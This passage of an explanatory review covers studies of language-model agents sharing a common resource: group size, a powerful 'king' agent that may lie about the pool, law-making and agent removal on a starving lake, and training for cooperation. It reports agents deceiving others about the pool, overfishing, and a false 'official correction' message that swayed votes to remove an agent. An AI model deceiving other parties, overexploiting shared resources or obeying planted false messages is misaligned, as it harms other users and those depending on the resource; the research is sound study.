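Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups in February 2026. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for agents that put either the group or themselves first, and then to turn each strategy into a program. Programs take little compute to run, so groups could have up to 256 members.

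The instruction to put the group first worked better for some models than others. In the common-pool game described earlier, groups made up entirely of programs written under this instruction reached a high total at every group size when Claude or GPT wrote the programs. When Gemini wrote them, groups of 64 reached a total only about halfway between the worst and best possible.

The researchers also simulated 512 users who could switch. After each round of games, a user compared results with another user chosen at random. The better the other had done, the more likely the user was to copy that user's choice of model and instruction. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the averages in the common-pool game were:

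| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose agents put the group first | 56% | 19% |
| Total reward (worst possible = 0%, best = 100%) | 91% | 15% |

Small groups protect cooperation in two ways. First, they are more likely to be entirely cooperative. If half of all users choose cooperative agents, one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely cooperative, while a group of 64 almost never will be. Entirely cooperative groups do very well, which encourages others to copy their members. Second, an agent that overuses the resource bears more of the damage in a small group. Under the game's formula, one agent extracting intensively from a full stock reduces the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four, but by only 0.8% in a group of 64.

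The exact figures depend on how strongly users respond to differences in payoff, but larger groups did worse at every strength tested. The model also leaves out reasons users might keep an agent that earns less, such as habit or conscience. It still shows how users could select for selfish agents without any developer intending it, which is an assumption of the instability argument in the previous section.

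### When one agent has more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, from May 2026, gives one of four agents an advantage over the rest. The pool holds up to $120, and whatever the agents leave doubles each round up to that limit. An agent scores 1 point for every $3 it takes and 1 point for every dollar in its quarter of what remains. An agent that takes another $3 therefore gains 1 point and loses 0.75, while the group as a whole loses 2 points.

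The temptation to overuse the pool is mild, and when agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main results preserved it in every run. Some models may have preserved it only until the last round. Groups running on Llama-3.3-70B scored 920 points every time, exactly what a group gets by taking the sustainable maximum for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth. Taking the sustainable maximum in all twelve rounds would have scored 960.

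In the other versions, the powerful agent moves last and sees what the others took. A "boss" has the same limit as everyone else, while a "king" may take all that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. Averaged over the six models, the pool survived in 90% of runs with equal power, 47% with a boss, 23% with a king and 13% with a king who could lie.

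All four agents in a group ran on the same model, so the difference came from the position, not from one agent being greedier. GPT-5 never lost the pool with equal power or with a boss, but lost it in every run with a king. GPT-4o preserved it in all five runs with a king, but lost it in two of five when the king could misreport. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The result still matters for reward design because a policy that looks restrained among equals may not stay restrained when nothing limits its catch.

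### Laws for a lake that cannot feed everyone

In the settings discussed so far, restraint could have preserved the resource without sacrificing anyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) uses a version of the GovSim lake where this is impossible. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish a month. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and when those run out it leaves the game permanently.

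The agents can also pass laws. After each harvest they talk, and any of them may propose a law written as a short computer program. The software tests the program on a copy of the lake, then shows the voters a one-sentence summary and a list of immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every month. It can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove agents from the lake.

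Rehm used three lakes and eight models, two from each of four developers: Mistral Large 3 and Small 4, Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini. Each model played each version five times. The last two columns give the share of runs that lasted twelve months without anyone starving.

| Lake | Capacity (tons) | Sustainable catch a month | Five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
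|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Duress | falls to 65 | falls to 32.5 (average 35) | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Fatal | falls to 56 | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped on the standard lake, though the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several lakes and outcomes. They made little difference on the other two lakes.

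The fatal lake is a hard test for the welfare functions. Its 28 tons a month can support four agents, but if all five share it equally, each gets 5.6 tons and they all starve once their savings are gone. Suppose an agent's return is 1 if it survives and 0 if it starves or has to leave. The sum of the returns is 4 if the group removes one agent and 0 if it removes nobody. But the minimum and the product are 0 either way, so maximin and Nash welfare can't distinguish losing one agent from losing all five. Leximin can, because when the worst-off agents tie, it compares the second-worst-off. Maximin can too if the group draws lots and we apply it to expected returns, since each agent then has a four-in-five chance of surviving.

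### What the agents proposed and rejected

The agents made 2,171 valid proposals on the three lakes and passed 531. The main types were:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal of agents named in the list of effects | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

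The agents therefore could think of removing members, but they almost always voted against it. On the fatal lake, 91 of the 118 proposals that named someone would have removed at least two agents, and only one of the 91 passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of the four removed agents voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five seem to have been there from the start, so the order of names in a list probably decided who stayed. The run counts as a success because nobody starved and one agent was still fishing at the end.

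Authors almost never named anyone in the program itself, and found out whom their rule would remove from the list of effects. When the list named only others, authors voted for their own law 66% of the time. When it named the author, they did so 19% of the time. (These figures are for the fatal lake, without extended reasoning.)

Agents can pass a law that doesn't work, even if it runs automatically and they can't disobey it. One group passed a law to pay poor agents without deducting the money from the treasury. The software allowed the law when nobody was poor enough to qualify, but would have cancelled every payment under it.

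Rehm tried three changes on the fatal lake. Letting agents reason at length raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, as did starting with 100 units in the treasury. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised it to 15%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The success rate was 27.5% both with extended reasoning and with a full treasury, but all eleven successes with extended reasoning involved removing agents. With a full treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members, because they could cover the shortage by redistributing savings. The sustainability score is the same, but maximin would rank the groups that kept everyone far higher. A reserve set aside in good times can therefore remove much of the conflict between preserving a resource and sparing each member, though the agents still had to pass a law to use it, and several models never managed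 to.

### How easily the vote changes

To find out what decides such votes, Rehm used the same law each time, one that removes a named agent, and varied only a short note at the start of the prompt. Each model voted many times, sometimes on removing another agent and sometimes on removing itself.

| Note | Votes to remove another agent | Votes to remove itself | The same, on the fatal lake |
|---|---|---|---|
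| None | 50% | 15% | 34% |
| Duty to the community | 56% | 51% | 91% |
| Look after your own survival | 63% | 1% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 40% | 8% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires proof of a violation and a warning | 22.5% | 5% | 14% |

On the fatal lake, a few sentences raised agents' willingness to remove themselves from 2.5% to 91%. The 91% figure is an upper limit on the effect of an appeal to duty, because the note also praised removal and promised a reward for sacrifice. The lack of a procedure deterred agents from removing another agent more than the prospect of that agent's death did. With every note, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, so they usually recognised a moral problem even when they voted yes.

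The way the ballot presented the removal also mattered. Rehm took a law from one of the games and changed when it would take effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when it would immediately remove an agent named on the ballot, and 55% of the time when it would remove an agent only if the stock later fell to 10 tons. Giving voters the full program instead of a summary lowered approval of both versions, but they still approved the delayed version more often. Most voters mentioned the removal in their reasons.

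Rehm interprets this as evidence that the form of a choice influences agents more than their ethical beliefs do. A more charitable explanation for part of the gap is that a removal that depends on a future crisis may never happen. People also accept emergency rules that they would reject if the rules applied to a particular person today. But this can't explain why agents with different notes voted so differently when the law and the lake were the same.

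False information was even more effective in a small test on Qwen 3.5 Flash. Rehm searched for a message that would make the model approve removing an agent from a lake with plenty of fish. The most effective message was written as an official correction, with false claims that fish were scarce, that the agent had agreed to leave and that it would receive support. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40. Designers who rely on agents' restraint therefore also have to control who can send them messages.

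### What training changes

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, from November 2025, trained models instead of only prompting them. In one of its games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and the roles vary. If both players claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points. If they always give every coin to the player who values it more, they average 50.

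The researchers trained agents on their own reward, on the sum of both rewards, and with a method called Advantage Alignment. It adds a term to each action's estimated advantage over the agent's usual behaviour:

A(own) + βγ × A(other) × P

Here A(other) is the other player's advantage, P is a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, β sets the strength of the term and γ is the discount factor. The agent learns to reciprocate because training favours actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done well (P is positive) and actions that hurt the other player when the agent has done badly (P is negative).

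| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward, with its own kind | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards, with its own kind | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards, against own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, with its own kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, against own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training agents on the sum of their rewards gave the best result when all agents were trained that way, but the worst for an agent that met a selfish opponent. Advantage Alignment produced smaller gains from cooperation but protected agents against exploitation. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because exploitation didn't increase its reward. The method isn't reliable yet, since two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour and the only other model family the researchers tried failed to learn at all.

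Ordinary alignment training may also affect cooperation. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, compared three stages of seven small open models: the base model, trained only to predict text, then the model after training on example answers, and finally after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several games, and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

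Training that makes a model more useful to its own user can apparently make a group of its copies less restrained. Seeing more history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after further training. In the common-pool game, with forty rounds visible, models at these three stages chose restraint about 65%, 31% and 23% of the time.

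Part of the difference may be that the base models respond little to the game. Their restraint hardly changed as overuse became more profitable, and a model that chose between two actions at random would show restraint half the time. But the fully trained models' restraint was 25 points higher when they were told there was a 99% chance of another round than when they were told the current round was the last.

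### How far this tests the welfare functions

Of the welfare functions in the earlier sections, these studies trained language models only on the sum of rewards, and not on maximin, Nash welfare, inequity aversion or a limit on depletion. The games used for this training had two players and no resource that grows back. The common-pool game used by Liu and colleagues has no stock either, because each round's payoffs depend only on that round's extraction. An instruction to put the group first is close to the sum as an objective, but the model isn't rewarded for achieving it.

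Some of the earlier results apply to language models anyway, because they don't depend on how an agent learns. Nash welfare ranks any outcome that leaves someone with nothing below every outcome that gives everyone something, whether the fishers are neural networks or people. An agent that bears only a fifth of the damage it causes has the same incentive to overfish however it makes its decisions. The exploitation of agents trained on the sum also follows from incentives, which is probably why it appears both in the small simulations and in language models.

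Results about learning are less likely to apply to language models. The gridworld agents started with no knowledge and had to learn over thousands of episodes that apples run out. Much of their difficulty with the team reward came from working out which agent had caused which outcome. A language model can read that the stock doubles each month and calculate the sustainable catch before its first move. We can therefore infer little about language models from the weight on others that was enough in Commons Harvest, or from the fairness exponent at which training became unstable. Finding the corresponding values for language models would require training them on these rewards.

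### Counting agents and counting people

Every welfare function so far has treated agents as the parties whose returns count. This is reasonable if each agent serves one person, but one user may run many. Suppose one user runs four of the five fishers on the lake and another user runs the fifth. The 50 tons that the lake yields each month can then go two ways:

| Division | Each of the first user's agents | Second user's agent | First user's total | Second user's total | Equality between agents | Equality between users |
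|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per agent | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Equal shares per user | 6.25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Both divisions total 50 tons. Maximin and Nash welfare rank the first division higher when calculated over agents, and the second higher when calculated over users. An agent trained with envy and guilt penalties would receive no penalty under the first division, because all five agents catch the same amount, even though one user gets four times as much as the other.

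To count users, a designer can add up the returns of all the agents that work for a user and apply the welfare function to these totals. For maximin, this gives

W = min(U₁, U₂, …)

where U₁ is the total return of the first user's agents, U₂ that of the second user's, and so on.

Equal shares per agent also encourage users to run more agents. Two users with one agent each get 25 tons a month. If one of them runs four agents, that user's share rises to 40 tons, and with nine agents it would be 45. The other user then has a reason to add copies too. If both end up with a hundred agents, each user gets 25 tons again, but 200 agents now share the lake, and the experiments with large groups suggest that restraint is harder to maintain there. A user can copy an agent almost immediately, whereas a fishing company needs money and time to build another boat.

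Voting has the same weakness. Under Rehm's majority rule, a user with three of the five agents could pass any law. On the fatal lake, a user with four could remove the fifth agent and keep all 28 tons. If the group instead removed one of the four copies, the first user would have 21 tons and the second 7. Both decisions leave four agents alive with 7 tons each, so a welfare function that counts agents gives them the same score, even though the second user gets 7 tons in one case and nothing in the other.

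The stock can benefit when one user controls several agents. Under the earlier assumptions, taking one extra ton from a full lake gains the user 1 ton but loses them 0.4 tons if they have one agent and 1.6 tons if they have four. Without discounting, agents that faithfully serve the user with four will therefore hold back even if they give no weight to anyone else. As with the agent that fenced off part of the orchard, concentrated control can protect the resource while making the division less equal.

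An equal division between users can still be unequal between people. If the user with four agents is a cooperative that feeds four villages, and the other user feeds one village of the same size, then 40 tons and 10 tons gives people equal shares. The same division is unequal if the first user is one person acting alone. People who depend on the lake but have no agent are left out of both calculations, just as newcomers who arrive after the lake is empty were left out of the twelve-month totals. A designer who wants fairness between people therefore has to know whom each agent serves, how many people that is and who else relies on the resource. The agents' rewards contain none of this information, and users who gain from being counted several times have a reason to hide it.
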